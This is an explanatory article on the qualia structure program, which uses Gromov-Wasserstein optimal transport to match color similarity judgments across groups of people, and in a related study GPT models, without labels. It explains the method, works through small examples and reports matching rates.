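# The qualia structure program: matching color experience across people and language models without labels

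## What is the qualia structure program, and what does it ask?

The qualia structure program is a line of research on consciousness led by the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya, of Monash University and the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, with Masafumi Oizumi of the University of Tokyo and others. It describes an experience by its relations to other experiences, chiefly by how similar people judge them to be. Its best-known study, *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), asked whether one group's similarity judgments among 93 colors are enough to identify the same colors in another group's judgments, without labels for the colors. Members of the same team have also asked this question about GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT.

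Shared color words do not settle whether two people have the same experience of red. Each learned the word from speakers who used it for things like tomatoes and fire engines, so each attaches it to whatever experience those things produce. If tomatoes had always given one of them the experience that grass gives the other, and the reverse, both would still call tomatoes red and grass green. Philosophers call this case the inverted spectrum and have argued about it since John Locke. In the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), Oizumi proposes separating the experience from its label. He says it is very hard to explain the experience of red by pointing to red itself, but easy to report that red is closer to pink than to green. The plan is to collect as many such reports as possible.

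A quale (plural qualia) is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing green or feeling a toothache. Kawakita and colleagues use the word in this broad sense and take no position on whether qualia also have a private core that nobody could communicate. They assume only that researchers can measure some properties of qualia through the relations among them. The pattern of those relations is the qualia structure.

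### From judgments to a structure

The raw material is the similarity judgment. In the color study, a participant saw two colored discs on a grey background for a quarter of a second and then chose a number, from 0 for most similar to 7 for most dissimilar. (Participants with a color vision deficiency used a slightly different scale.) The answer requires no color word. Enough such answers fill a dissimilarity matrix, a table that gives for every pair of colors how different people judge them to be. Here is one for four colors, with invented numbers:

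| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Orange | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Green | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

An embedding places each color in the table as a point in space so that the distances between points match the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. Four points drawn on a flat sheet of paper can match every number in this table to within rounding. Real judgments of 93 colors need more dimensions and fit less closely.

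People may judge red followed by pink differently from pink followed by red, as Closer to Truth's *Tsuchiya's Relational Approach to Qualia* notes in a summary that Tsuchiya checked. An ordinary embedding can't represent that difference, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

The judgments may reflect things other than experience. A participant who knows that orange lies between red and yellow can use that knowledge when choosing a number. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgments may carry semantic concepts and other cognitive information, and they describe what they estimate as an approximation of the qualia structure, or one measurable aspect of it. "Measured structure" here means the structure that the judgments yield. In the color study, it is the structure of a group. Each participant judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs,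 so the researchers pooled many people's answers to fill a table, and the "my" and "your" in the paper's title refer to groups.

### Comparing structures with and without labels

After estimating each person's structure, the program's second step is to compare the structures of different people. Neuroscientists usually compare dissimilarity matrices using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They put the stimuli in the same order in both matrices, so that the red–orange cell of one lines up with the red–orange cell of the other, and then calculate how strongly the two sets of numbers correlate. This comparison is supervised because the stimulus labels determine in advance which cells are matched. It assumes that the experience a red disc evokes in one person corresponds to the experience the same disc evokes in another.

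That is harmless for many purposes, but it assumes part of the answer to the question about red. In the first preprint of the color study, *Is my 'red' your 'red'?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) complained that conventional methods "largely sidestep the issue" because they exclude the possibility that my "red" might be your "blue". The published article adds that my red could equally correspond to your green, your purple, or something between your orange and your pink.

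The four-color table can illustrate the problem with a second person whose experiences of red and green are swapped, as are her experiences of orange and blue. A red disc and an orange disc give her the experiences that green and blue give the first person, so she rates that pair 4 instead of 3. By the same reasoning, she rates green–blue 3, red–blue 5 and orange–green 6, while red–green stays at 7 and orange–blue at 6. The correlation between the two tables under the usual labels is about 0.82, which an analyst would normally read as good agreement, even though all four of her color experiences are swapped. The tables match exactly when red is paired with green and orange with blue, but the supervised comparison never tests that pairing.

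In unsupervised alignment, the analyst removes the labels from both sets of colors, looks for the correspondence that makes the distances within one set best agree with those within the other, and then restores the labels to check whether red was matched with red. A label here is the identity of the stimulus, the disc on the screen. Color words played no part in the ratings. Four colors allow 24 one-to-one pairings, few enough to check by hand. Because 93 colors allow far too many, the team uses Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which searches for the correspondence that best preserves the distances within each set.

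The invented example works because no two of the four colors have the same set of distances to the others. If the exchange had left every distance unchanged, the two people's tables would have been identical, and no comparison of them could have revealed the exchange.

### Typical and red-green deficient color vision

People with typical color vision have three kinds of cone in the retina, cells that respond most strongly to long, medium or short wavelengths of light. The visual system tells reds from greens mainly by comparing the responses of the long- and medium-wavelength cones. In most people with a color vision deficiency, one of these two kinds is unusual. In protanomaly the long-wavelength cone has a shifted sensitivity, and in deuteranomaly the medium-wavelength cone does. Either shift makes the two kinds respond more alike, so reds and greens are harder to tell apart. In the stronger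 forms, protanopia and deuteranopia, one of the two kinds does not function at all, and vision is dichromatic, meaning that it relies on only two kinds of cone. Deficiencies of the short-wavelength cone, which affect blues and yellows, are much rarer. "Color-blind" is misleading for most of these people. Reports from the rare individuals born with one typical and one dichromatic eye suggest that even red-green dichromats see blues and yellows. Kawakita and colleagues call participants with ordinary vision "color-neurotypical" (here simply color-typical) and the others color-atypical. They checked for color-atypical participants with an online version of the Ishihara test, in which typical viewers can read a number in a field of colored dots and most people with a red-green deficiency cannot. Their plates did not screen for blue-yellow deficiency, but because it is so rare, the color-atypical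 group is very probably made up overwhelmingly of people with some degree of red-green deficiency.

### Where the program came from

The first step of the program dates back to at least 1960, when Helm and Tucker, in *Individual Differences in the Structure of Color Perception*, had nine color-typical and four color-deficient observers judge ten color chips and derived similarity values for every pair. In 1964 Helm reported that the typical observers' results closely resembled one another and came very close to the Munsell notation, a standard system that orders colors by hue, lightness and strength. The color-deficient observers' results had a shortened red–green axis. They also needed more than two dimensions, apparently because these observers underestimated large distances, especially in the red–green direction. *Multidimensional scaling of subjective colors by color-blind observers*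 describes the same shortening in five red-green-deficient people who judged the illusory colors produced by flickering patterns such as Benham's disk, so the effect does not depend on colored surfaces. In 1988 Tarow Indow published a long article in *Psychological Review* on multidimensional studies of the Munsell colors.

The program took its tables and embeddings from this literature, along with an early sign of where color-typical and color-atypical people would differ. According to Kawakita and colleagues, earlier work had not examined whether relations alone are enough to identify a quale. The psychologist Stephen Palmer had, however, carefully examined the philosophical side of that problem in 1999. He used what was known about color similarity and color categories to ask which exchanges of color experience would show up in behavior. A literal inversion, in which a person experiences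 the rainbow in reverse, would be detectable because color space lacks the necessary symmetry. Three other exchanges might go undetected, depending on which color categories matter. Under what Palmer called the isomorphism constraint, behavior can reveal the relations among a person's color experiences but nothing below that level. If he is right, similarity judgments can reveal at most the structure of those experiences.

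Tsuchiya came to the idea from mathematics. In *A relational approach to consciousness*, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021) observe that people describe a red quale through other experiences ("red like this wine"). They compare this with the way linguists explain a word through other words or cosmologists study a black hole through its effect on its neighbors. They support the approach with the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows, or relations, between them. The lemma implies that two objects in a category are equivalent exactly when all their relations within it are equivalent, so they can be compared without knowing what they are in themselves.

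Tsuchiya and Saigo also consider an objection. If an unfamiliar creature has three experiences, and the first is more like the second than like the third, that fact does not reveal whether they are reds, greens or even smells. They reply that one or two relations are too few to identify an experience, but the whole collection can. The reply has some force, but the lemma only partly supports it. The lemma concerns two objects within a single category and requires all the relations between them and the other objects. Their main example stays within one category, because one person can directly compare redness at the center of vision with redness at the edge. Two people's experiences do not form a single category in this way, because nobody can directly compare one person's red with another's.

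A first Japanese grant ran from October 2020 to March 2023, according to KAKEN, the public database of Japanese research grants. Tsuchiya (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between the structure of qualia and the structure of information processing*, describes a plan for three groups with a budget of 65 million yen. One group would measure visual qualia structures, another would find the brain activity that underlies them, and the third would compare them with the structure of the information in that activity. The preprint of the color study followed in 2023. A larger project called Qualia Structure began on 1 April of that year and runs until 31 March 2028, according to its KAKEN entry. The project's website lists six groups. Tsuchiya heads the one for experimental psychology and mathematics, Oizumi heads the one for information structures, and the others cover phenomenology, child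 development, brain measurement, and the emergence of symbols. Color remains the main example, but Kuwamizu, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Sport Qualia*, propose using the approach to find where a coach's and an athlete's sensations differ.

### What the authors claim

The color study makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Kawakita and colleagues write that if alignment without labels maps red to red, orange to orange and so on, this "should serve as one of the necessary conditions" for two people to have the same experiences. It is not sufficient evidence that they do. In *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, a reply to two critics of the preprint, Moharramipour and Lau, the team explains that it assumes identical qualia yield identical similarity relations, but does not claim that identical similarity relations imply identical qualia. Large language models also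 produce color similarities that align with those of color-typical people, and in the color study Kawakita and colleagues decline to conclude from this that the models are conscious or have human-like qualia.

They reached this wording gradually. In the abstract of a 2024 workshop version, also titled *Is my "red" your "red"?*, they wrote that one color-typical person's "red" "is indeed" another's, with the qualification "from a structural perspective". The 2025 article calls the two "relationally equivalent", and in their reply to the critics the authors say they have moderated their philosophical overreach. *New Scientist* was less careful, calling the study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same subjective experiences of color, as quoted in IAI's philosophical commentary *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Tsuchiya's own hopes for the program also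 go further than the article. A lecture slide by Tsuchiya (2025) summarizes the Yoneda lemma as "If the relations are the same, the two are the same". Applied across people, this is the claim that the authors disavow in their reply.

The article also conjectures that people whose structures do not map exactly onto each other must have different experiences. This is the contrapositive of the assumption that identical qualia yield identical relations, so the two are equivalent and the conjecture is not a separate one. If the assumption holds, a failed match is more informative than a successful one, because it would establish that two experiences differ. This requires that the judgments measured the qualia structure faithfully and that the search did not miss a better correspondence.

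## How can two sets of colors be matched without labels?

Kawakita and colleagues match two unlabeled tables of distances using Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWOT). The method produces a transport plan, which shows how strongly each color in one set matches each color in the other. It also produces the Gromov-Wasserstein distance (GWD), which measures how much the distances in the two tables still disagree under the best plan.

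Optimal transport can be pictured as finding the way to move sand from one set of piles to another with the least total effort. The ordinary version needs a measure of effort for every route, typically the distance from the old place to the new one. There are no such distances between one person's colors and another's. In 2011, Facundo Mémoli described a version that needs only the distances within each set. It adds a penalty for every pair of points whose distance changes when the plan moves them to the other set. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) used this version to match the vocabularies of different languages without a dictionary, and the color study follows much of its procedure.

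### The objective

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is

```
GWD = min over Γ of  Σ (D_ij − D'_kl)² · Γ_ik · Γ_jl
```

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. D_ij is the dissimilarity of colors i and j in the first set, and D'_kl is the dissimilarity of colors k and l in the second. Γ (capital gamma) is the transport plan, a table with a row for each color in the first set and a column for each color in the second. Its entry Γ_ik is the amount of sand that moves from i to k.

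The bracket compares a distance from one set, D_ij, with a distance from the other, D'_kl. The product Γ_ik · Γ_jl is large only if the plan matches i with k and j with l, so a difference between the two distances adds to the total only to the extent that the plan makes both matches. Because the difference is squared, a difference of 2 counts four times as much as a difference of 1.

No entry in the table Γ may be negative. Each row must add up to the weight of its color in the first set, and each column to the weight of its color in the second. Kawakita and colleagues give each of the n colors in a set the same weight, 1/n, so the whole table adds up to 1. These constraints ensure that every color is matched in full, but they allow its weight to be split among several colors in the other set. In a one-to-one matching, each row has a single nonzero entry of 1/n, and the cost is the average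 squared discrepancy over all n² ordered pairs of colors.

In the color study, the D values are distances between points in an embedding that the team fitted to the pooled ratings. In its study of GPT models, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), the team used the averaged ratings directly. GWOT works with either kind of value because it needs only the two tables.

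### Three points by hand

Suppose the first set has three points, a, b and c, with distances ab = 1, bc = 2 and ac = 3. The second set has points x, y and z, with xy = 3, yz = 1 and xz = 2. In a one-to-one matching of three points, each match has weight 1/3, so each nonzero product Γ_ik · Γ_jl is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Each pair of points counts twice, once in each order.

If a goes to x, b to y and c to z, the distances 1, 2 and 3 meet the distances 3, 1 and 2. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, so the cost is 12/9, or about 1.33. If a goes to y, b to z and c to x, then 1 meets 1, 2 meets 2, 3 meets 3, and the cost is 0. These are all six possibilities:

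| a goes to | b goes to | c goes to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | z | x | 0 |
| x | z | y | 4/9 |
| z | y | x | 4/9 |
| x | y | z | 12/9 |
| z | x | y | 12/9 |
| y | x | z | 16/9 |

The matching used no labels, and the mismatch is 0 because the two sets have the same shape. More generally, *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026) states that, under mild assumptions, the GWD is zero if and only if some correspondence between the two sets preserves every distance.

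The method is closely related to representational similarity analysis (RSA). The squared bracket expands to D² + D'² − 2DD'. Since the weights are fixed, the first two terms contribute the same amount under every plan (56/9 in this example). Only the product term varies, and it lowers the cost most when large distances are paired with large ones and small with small. For one-to-one matchings, the lowest-cost pairing therefore also gives the highest ordinary correlation between the two tables. RSA computes this correlation for the pairing given by the labels, while GWOT searches for the pairing that maximizes it. In the earlier four-color example, matching by the usual labels has a cost of 0.5 and the swapped pairing has a cost of 0.

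### Symmetry and noise

The three-point example has one clear answer because its three distances are all different. If b instead lies exactly halfway between a and c, so that ab = bc = 1 and ac = 2, and the second set, a', b' and c', has the same distances, then two matchings preserve every distance equally well. One pairs each point with its namesake, and the other swaps the ends, pairing a with c' and c with a'. An undetectable inverted spectrum would need a symmetry of this kind.

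In principle, a slight asymmetry is enough to identify the correct matching. If bc is 1.2 and ac is 2.2 in both sets, the correct matching still has a mismatch of 0, and exchanging a and c gives a mismatch of (0.04 + 0.04) × 2/9, or about 0.018. That margin is very small. The third-best matching has a mismatch of 0.44, about 25 times that of the exchange.

Suppose the judgments for the second set are a little off, so that a'b' comes out as 1.15 instead of 1 and b'c' as 1.05 instead of 1.2. The correct matching now has an error of 0.010 and the exchange only 0.001, which makes the wrong matching the best fit. A more thorough search would only find the exchange more reliably, and avoiding this mistake requires more accurate judgments.

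The same calculation works for any number of colors. When an analyst compares a set of n colors with itself but exchanges colors i and j, the mismatch is 4/n² times the sum, over all the other colors, of the squared difference between each color's distance to i and its distance to j. Two neighboring shades of red are at almost the same distance from every other color, so exchanging them produces very little mismatch. Exchanging a red with a green produces far more if the people judging can easily tell them apart. Small errors in the ratings should therefore be much more likely to lead to swaps between neighboring shades than between distant colors.

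### Why the search is difficult

There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match two sets of 93 colors one-to-one, so a computer checking a trillion per second would need more than 10¹²⁴ years to try them all.

Because a color can be matched partly to each of several others, a computer can start with any matching plan and improve it in small steps. This would be enough to find the best plan if the problem were convex. In a convex problem, the mismatch of a plan halfway between two others is never larger than the average of their mismatches, and steps that keep reducing the mismatch always lead to the smallest one possible.

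The symmetric example shows that the matching problem is not convex. The correct matching and the exchange both cost 0. The plan halfway between them sends b to b' and splits a and c equally between a' and c'. Because a is split, the distance from a to itself, which is 0, is compared with the distance from a' to c', which is 2. Such discrepancies add up to a cost of 8/9. The two good matchings therefore lie in separate valleys, with higher costs between them. In the version with bc = 1.2, the exchange is still at the bottom of its own valley, so a downhill search that starts close to it will stop there, at a cost of 0.018, although a plan that costs 0 exists. Houry and colleagues write more generally that the local minima encode the symmetries of the matching problem.

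Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that finding the global minimum in the one-to-one version is essentially the quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in a manageable time as the number of items grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some cases are still easy, but when a search finds a good plan, we usually can't prove that it is the best.

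### Entropy regularization

The usual remedy is to smooth the problem. Kawakita and colleagues subtract ε·H(Γ) from the objective, where H(Γ) is the entropy of the plan and ε (epsilon) is a positive number they choose. Entropy is highest when the plan spreads every color evenly over all possible partners and lowest when each color has only one partner. Because the objective is minimized, subtracting entropy favors spread-out plans, and a larger ε favors them more strongly.

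Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set out the algorithm, which repeats the following steps:

1. Take the current plan. For every color i in the first set and every color k in the second, calculate the cost of matching i with k if all the other colors stay where the plan has them.
2. Turn each cost c into a weight, exp(−c/ε), so that cheap matches get large weights and expensive ones small weights.
3. Rescale the rows of the resulting table, then the columns, then the rows again, until every row and column adds up to the required amount. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm.
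4. Use the rescaled table as the new plan, and stop when it no longer changes.

The first three-point example shows what ε does in the second step. Suppose the current plan is the correct one, with a at y, b at z and c at x. The cost of matching a is 0 with y, 1 with z and about 6.3 with x. With ε = 1, the three weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.002, so a good deal of a's sand may go to z. With ε = 0.2, they are 1, 0.007 and nearly 0, and the plan is close to one-to-one.

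Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that large values of ε gave smoother and faster progress but somewhat less accurate matches, while small values gave sharper plans but a harder, more non-convex problem. The entropy term also distorts the score. Houry and colleagues explain that when ε is above zero, a set compared with itself no longer scores zero. Kawakita and colleagues therefore use the original objective, without the entropy term, for the final comparison of plans.

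A row of the plan, multiplied by n, can be read as the probabilities that a color corresponds to each color in the other set. These probabilities don't measure confidence, because the same two tables can give rows that are more concentrated or more spread out depending on ε.

In the first step, the objective for 93 colors has 93⁴ terms, or about 75 million. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola credit Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon with a rearrangement that replaces the fourth power with a third for suitable loss functions, including the squared difference. That leaves roughly 1.6 million multiplications per step, which makes it practical to run the search hundreds of times.

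### Random starts and GWTune

A single run ends in whichever local minimum it reaches, so the team runs the optimization many times and keeps the best result. It uses GWTune, a toolbox written by Masaru Sasaki, Ken Takeda, Kota Abe and Masafumi Oizumi. Oizumi Lab's *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)*, the page that accompanies the code, describes tuning as essential for finding good local minima. GWTune uses one existing package, Optuna, to pick the values of ε to try and another, Python Optimal Transport, to carry out the optimization.

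For each pair of groups in the color study, Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 200 times with values of ε between 0.02 and 0.2. Optuna's sampler chose these values using the results of earlier runs, concentrating on promising ones rather than spacing them evenly. Each run started from a new random plan, with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then rescaled to satisfy the constraints. The team kept the plan with the lowest GWD from the 200 runs. The GPT study used 500 runs with ε between 0.0001 and 0.1.

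This choice did not use the color labels. Keeping the plan with the most correct matches would have made the analysis supervised and inflated the matching rate.

The search keeps the plan with the lowest GWD it finds, so that GWD is an upper limit on the true minimum. More runs can only lower it or leave it unchanged. In the GPT study, Kawakita and colleagues say that the search is not guaranteed to find a global optimum.

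### Does a low GWD go with correct matches?

Choosing the plan with the lowest GWD makes sense only if plans that fit the distances better also tend to match the right items. The word-embedding study provided evidence for this in a case where the right answers were known. A word embedding represents each word as a point in space, based on how the word is used in a large body of text. "Cat" lies near "dog" in English, and "gato" lies near "perro" in Spanish. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola matched such spaces by their internal distances and checked the results against bilingual dictionaries. During the search, the objective closely tracked translation accuracy, even though the program had no access to the dictionaries.

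Without labels, the method's best match was a correct translation for 81.7% of the test words from English to Spanish, compared with 81.2% for a standard supervised method trained on 5,000 translated word pairs. From English to Russian, the unsupervised method scored 45.1% and the supervised one 51.7%. On a harder collection of embeddings, from less comparable texts, the unsupervised method translated only 6.8% of English words correctly into Finnish. Rescaling the two distance tables to the same range raised this to 18.3%, still well below the 33.5% that another unsupervised method achieved.

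The method can recover thousands of correct matches from distances alone, but its accuracy drops considerably when the two spaces differ more in shape. Matchings with a low GWD tend to be correct, but in the noisy three-point example the wrong matching has the lower GWD.

### Overlaying the two embeddings

A transport plan is a table of 8,649 numbers and is hard to read, so the team also plots the two sets of colors in one space. An embedding has no natural orientation, because rotating or reflecting it leaves every distance unchanged. The team therefore has to align one embedding with the other before plotting them together.

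The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that best aligns two embeddings. Let X and Y be tables whose columns are the coordinates of the colors in the first and second embeddings. The matrix Γ rearranges the second set's colors according to the plan, so that each lines up with its partners in the first. The best Q minimizes the sum of the squared entries of X − QYΓ. When Γ is known, a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives this Q directly.

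In one dimension, the matching is simple enough to do by eye. If the first embedding places a, b and c at 0, 1 and 3, and the second places y, z and x at 0, −1 and −3, then multiplying the second by −1 puts y on a, z on b and x on c without changing the distances between its points.

Kawakita and colleagues describe the plan as a rough correspondence and the overlay as a finer one. For instance, if the plan spreads a red over several neighboring reds, the rotated points can still show which of them is closest. But the overlay is not independent evidence that the match is right, because the rotation Q is computed from the plan and will be wrong if the plan is wrong.

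### Matching rates and chance

The labels return only at the end, for scoring. For each color in the first set, the analyst finds the largest entry in its row of the plan. If that entry belongs to the same stimulus in the second set, the color counts as matched. The share of matched colors is the top-1 matching rate. For the top-k rate, it is enough that the same stimulus is among the k largest entries in the row. Here is an invented plan for three colors, with each row multiplied by 3 so that it adds up to 1:

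| | Red | Orange | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Orange | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Yellow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Red's strongest match is red. Orange's strongest match is yellow and yellow's is orange, so the top-1 rate is one in three. Orange and yellow each have the correct color as their second-strongest match, so the top-2 rate is 100%. Top-k rates are useful for sets with many neighboring shades, because the top-1 rate doesn't distinguish between matching red to a similar shade and matching it to green.

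With 93 colors, the top-1, top-3 and top-5 rates expected from guessing are 1.1%, 3.2% and 5.4% (1/93, 3/93 and 5/93). Kawakita and colleagues estimated these chance levels by scoring 10,000 random plans that satisfied the constraints, and took the middle 95% of the scores as the range to expect by chance. A random one-to-one matching gets one color right on average and four or more right about one time in fifty, so a single top-1 rate of 4.3% (four colors) is only weak evidence of a real correspondence.

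Beating chance is also a low bar, because a plan can do it without distinguishing similar shades. Suppose the 93 colors fell into ten families of about nine shades, and a plan matched every color to the right family but to a random shade within it. Its top-1 rate would be about 11%, ten times the chance level.

### Reading the two numbers together

The GWD shows how well the distances fit and takes no account of the labels. The matching rate shows whether the labels agree and takes no account of the fit. An analyst needs both:

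| | High matching rate | Low matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Low GWD** | Same structure, same correspondence | Similar structure, but a shifted correspondence or a symmetry |
| **High GWD** | Same correspondence, but different distances | The structures differ, or the search failed |

Supervised methods are least able to detect the combination of a low GWD and a low matching rate. *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations* (Takeda, Abe and colleagues, 2025), a study of brain recordings from mice and people, distinguishes several ways two structures can correspond. Every item may match itself, or most may while a few trade places. Items may match only as groups, so that fruits match fruits but an apple may match any fruit. Or nearly all items may shift in a consistent way, which can happen when the structure has a simple symmetry,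 such as that of a circle. The correlation under the usual labels can be high in all of these cases. The toolbox paper, *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience*, also presents the ability to tell one-to-one, group-to-group and shifted mappings apart as the method's main advantage.

Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle are an extreme case. The circle can be rotated to twelve positions, each of which can also be reflected, so 24 matchings preserve every distance between hues exactly. Only one of them matches every hue with itself. If the search lands on one of the 24 at random, the expected top-1 rate is one in twelve, the same as chance, so two identical structures would look unrelated to anyone who saw only the matching rate. In the transport plan, the rotation or reflection would appear as a regular pattern of large entries away from the diagonal.

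Two groups can have both a high GWD and a high matching rate if they use the rating scale differently. Doubling every distance in the second set of the first three-point example would leave the best one-to-one matching unchanged and fully correct, but would raise its mismatch in distances from 0 to about 3.1. The GPT study avoids this particular problem by rescaling every table to run from 0 to 1.

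No fixed value separates a low GWD from a high one, because GWD depends on the scale of the distances and the noise in the judgments. A practical baseline is the GWD between groups that should agree. In the color study, Kawakita and colleagues compare the GWD between color-typical and color-atypical groups with the GWDs between groups of the same kind.

The search may still have failed, and the labels can help to check this. An analyst can calculate the GWD of the plan that matches every color with itself and compare it with the lowest GWD from the search. If the same-color plan has a lower GWD, the search missed a better plan. If it has a higher GWD, matching every color with itself is not the best fit to the judgments, even if the search missed other, better plans.

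## Do groups of people with the same kind of color vision align?

Groups of people with the same kind of color vision do align, in that most colors match either themselves or a similar shade. Kawakita and colleagues repeatedly split color-typical people at random into two groups and matched the groups' judgments of 93 colors without labels. On average, 51% of the colors matched most strongly with the same color in the other group, and 94% had it among their five strongest matches. Groups of color-atypical people matched each other about equally well, at 57% and 95%. Each group pooled the answers of 128 people, so the results don't show that any two individuals have the same structure.

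### The participants and the task

The 93 colors came from an earlier study of how children learn color words, which took them from the Practical Color Co-ordinate System, a Japanese system for ordering colors. Pairing every color with every other gives 4,278 pairs. The researchers added the 93 pairs in which both discs have the same color, for a total of 4,371.

The researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants used their own computers, so the researchers could not control the screens' brightness or color settings, and the same red may have looked somewhat different on different screens. Pooling many people's answers reduces the effect of any one screen, but these differences still add noise.

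Each trial showed a cross in the center of the screen for 250 milliseconds, then the two discs on opposite sides of the center for another 250 milliseconds. The researchers kept the display short because people given more time look directly at the discs for varying lengths of time. They also varied the position of the discs so that the eye would not adapt to the colors from one trial to the next. Participants first did nine practice trials, with feedback that translated the numbers into words such as "Very Similar" and "Different".

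Each color-typical participant rated 162 pairs twice, in the same order each time. These 324 trials included 20 attention checks, in which an instruction to click a particular number appeared in place of the discs. Color-atypical participants did a version half as long, with a slightly different layout.

### Who was left out

The researchers removed anyone who did not finish, who scored below 77% on the attention checks, or whose first and second sets of ratings correlated below 0.5. This left 426 of the 488 color-typical participants.

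Kawakita and colleagues don't report testing the color vision of this group, which came from the general population. Around 8% of men and 0.5% of women of European descent have a red-green deficiency. At those rates, about 18 of the 426 participants would have had one if the group had equal numbers of men and women and nobody screened them at recruitment. Their answers would have blurred the typical structure a little, but about equally in both halves of a random split.

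The rules for the color-atypical group were much stricter. Of 548 people who described themselves as color-blind, 257 (47%) remained after the same checks and a modified 28-plate Ishihara test. The researchers excluded anyone who read more than 80% of the 16 standard plates, suspecting they were not red-green color-blind. The other 12 plates had shifted colors that made the number readable with any kind of color vision. Anyone who failed many of these was probably pretending to be color-blind, and the researchers set the cut-off at 80% here too.

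Under the cut-off for the standard plates, a participant could read 12 of the 16 and still be in the color-atypical group, so the group probably ranges from people who confuse a few reds and greens to people who cannot tell many of them apart.

### From 9,600 ratings to a table of distances

For each group of 128 people, the researchers drew 75 ratings at random from every member. They chose 75 because it was the smallest number of different pairs that any participant had judged, so everyone could contribute equally. This gives 9,600 ratings per group, or about 2.2 per pair. If each person's 75 pairs were chosen at random, about 480 pairs (11%) would have no rating in a given group, and another quarter would have only one.

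The embedding fills these gaps. If nobody in a group compared a certain orange with a certain purple, the ratings of both against reds, pinks and blues still limit how far apart the two can be. The fitting program gives every color 20 coordinates and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

```
Σ (D_ij − S_ij)²  +  λ · Σ |x_im|
```

S_ij is a rating of colors i and j, D_ij is the straight-line distance between their points, and x_im is coordinate m of color i. The first sum, over all the ratings, is small when the distances match people's ratings. The second sum, over all the coordinates, is an L1 penalty. It penalizes large coordinates, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly.

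The penalty is meant to prevent overfitting, which is fitting the noise in the data. The 93 colors have 1,860 coordinates in total, but only about five ratings per coordinate. Suppose two colors are 3 apart along the first coordinate, but their ratings average 3.2. Separating them by 1.1 along a second coordinate would bring the distance to 3.2. This would reduce the squared error by only 0.04 per rating, while increasing the penalty by at least 1.1 times λ. Unless λ is tiny, a coordinate is worth using only if it improves the distances for many pairs, and the penalty shrinks the others toward zero. The embedding therefore has fewer than 20 effective dimensions.

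The researchers chose λ by cross-validation. They divided the ratings into five parts, fitted the embedding to four and measured how well it predicted the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted each part once. They kept the λ with the smallest prediction errors. An embedding fitted too closely to individual answers would predict the remaining ratings poorly.

An embedding always puts a color at zero distance from itself, so the ratings of same-color pairs don't affect the distances used in the Gromov-Wasserstein search.

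### The matching rates

For the color-typical comparison, the researchers drew two separate groups of 128 from the 426 participants, matched them, and repeated this 20 times. They did the same with the color-atypical participants. They also illustrated one of the 20 pairs of groups in detail for each population:

| | Top-1, mean of 20 | Top-3, mean of 20 | Top-5, mean of 20 | Top-1, illustrated pair | Correlation, illustrated pair |
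|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 38% | 0.88 |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% | 59% | 0.91 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | | |

All 20 splits were well above chance in both populations. The pair illustrated as typical matched less well than average, so its transport plan somewhat understates how well typical groups match.

For color-typical groups, an average of about 47 of the 93 colors matched exactly. For about 30 more, the right partner was the second or third strongest match, and for another 10 it was the fourth or fifth. Only about six colors had their right partner outside the top five.

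If the matching errors come from noisy ratings, they should fall on similar shades. Top-k rates alone can't show that they do, because a red's strongest match could be a green, with the red itself second. The overlaid embeddings are better evidence. In both illustrated pairs, similar colors from the two groups lie close together. When Kawakita and colleagues announced the study, Oizumi said that red mapped to "the same red or similar reddish colors".

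The match is still much finer than the basic color families. The imagined plan described earlier, in which each color is matched to a random shade in the right family, would have top-1, top-3 and top-5 rates of about 11%, 32% and 54%. The typical groups did far better, so their judgments also contain a good deal of information that identifies individual shades within a family.

In a lecture, Tsuchiya (2025) summarized the finding as "high accuracy of alignment among normal trichromats", people with three working kinds of cone. That summary is fair if a match only has to fall in the right general region of color space, but about half the colors are not matched to their exact counterparts.

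The top-1 rate also depends on how the analyst scores the match. On an earlier poster, Kawakita and colleagues divided the same number of color-typical participants into five groups of 85 or 86, rotated one embedding onto another, and scored the nearest colors. The top-1, top-3 and top-5 rates were 75.8%, 90.8% and 94.2%. The top-1 rate is 25 percentage points higher than in the article, but the top-5 rate is almost the same, so the choice of analysis seems to matter mostly for telling similar colors apart. The groups and the embedding method also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

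### Are color-atypical people more alike?

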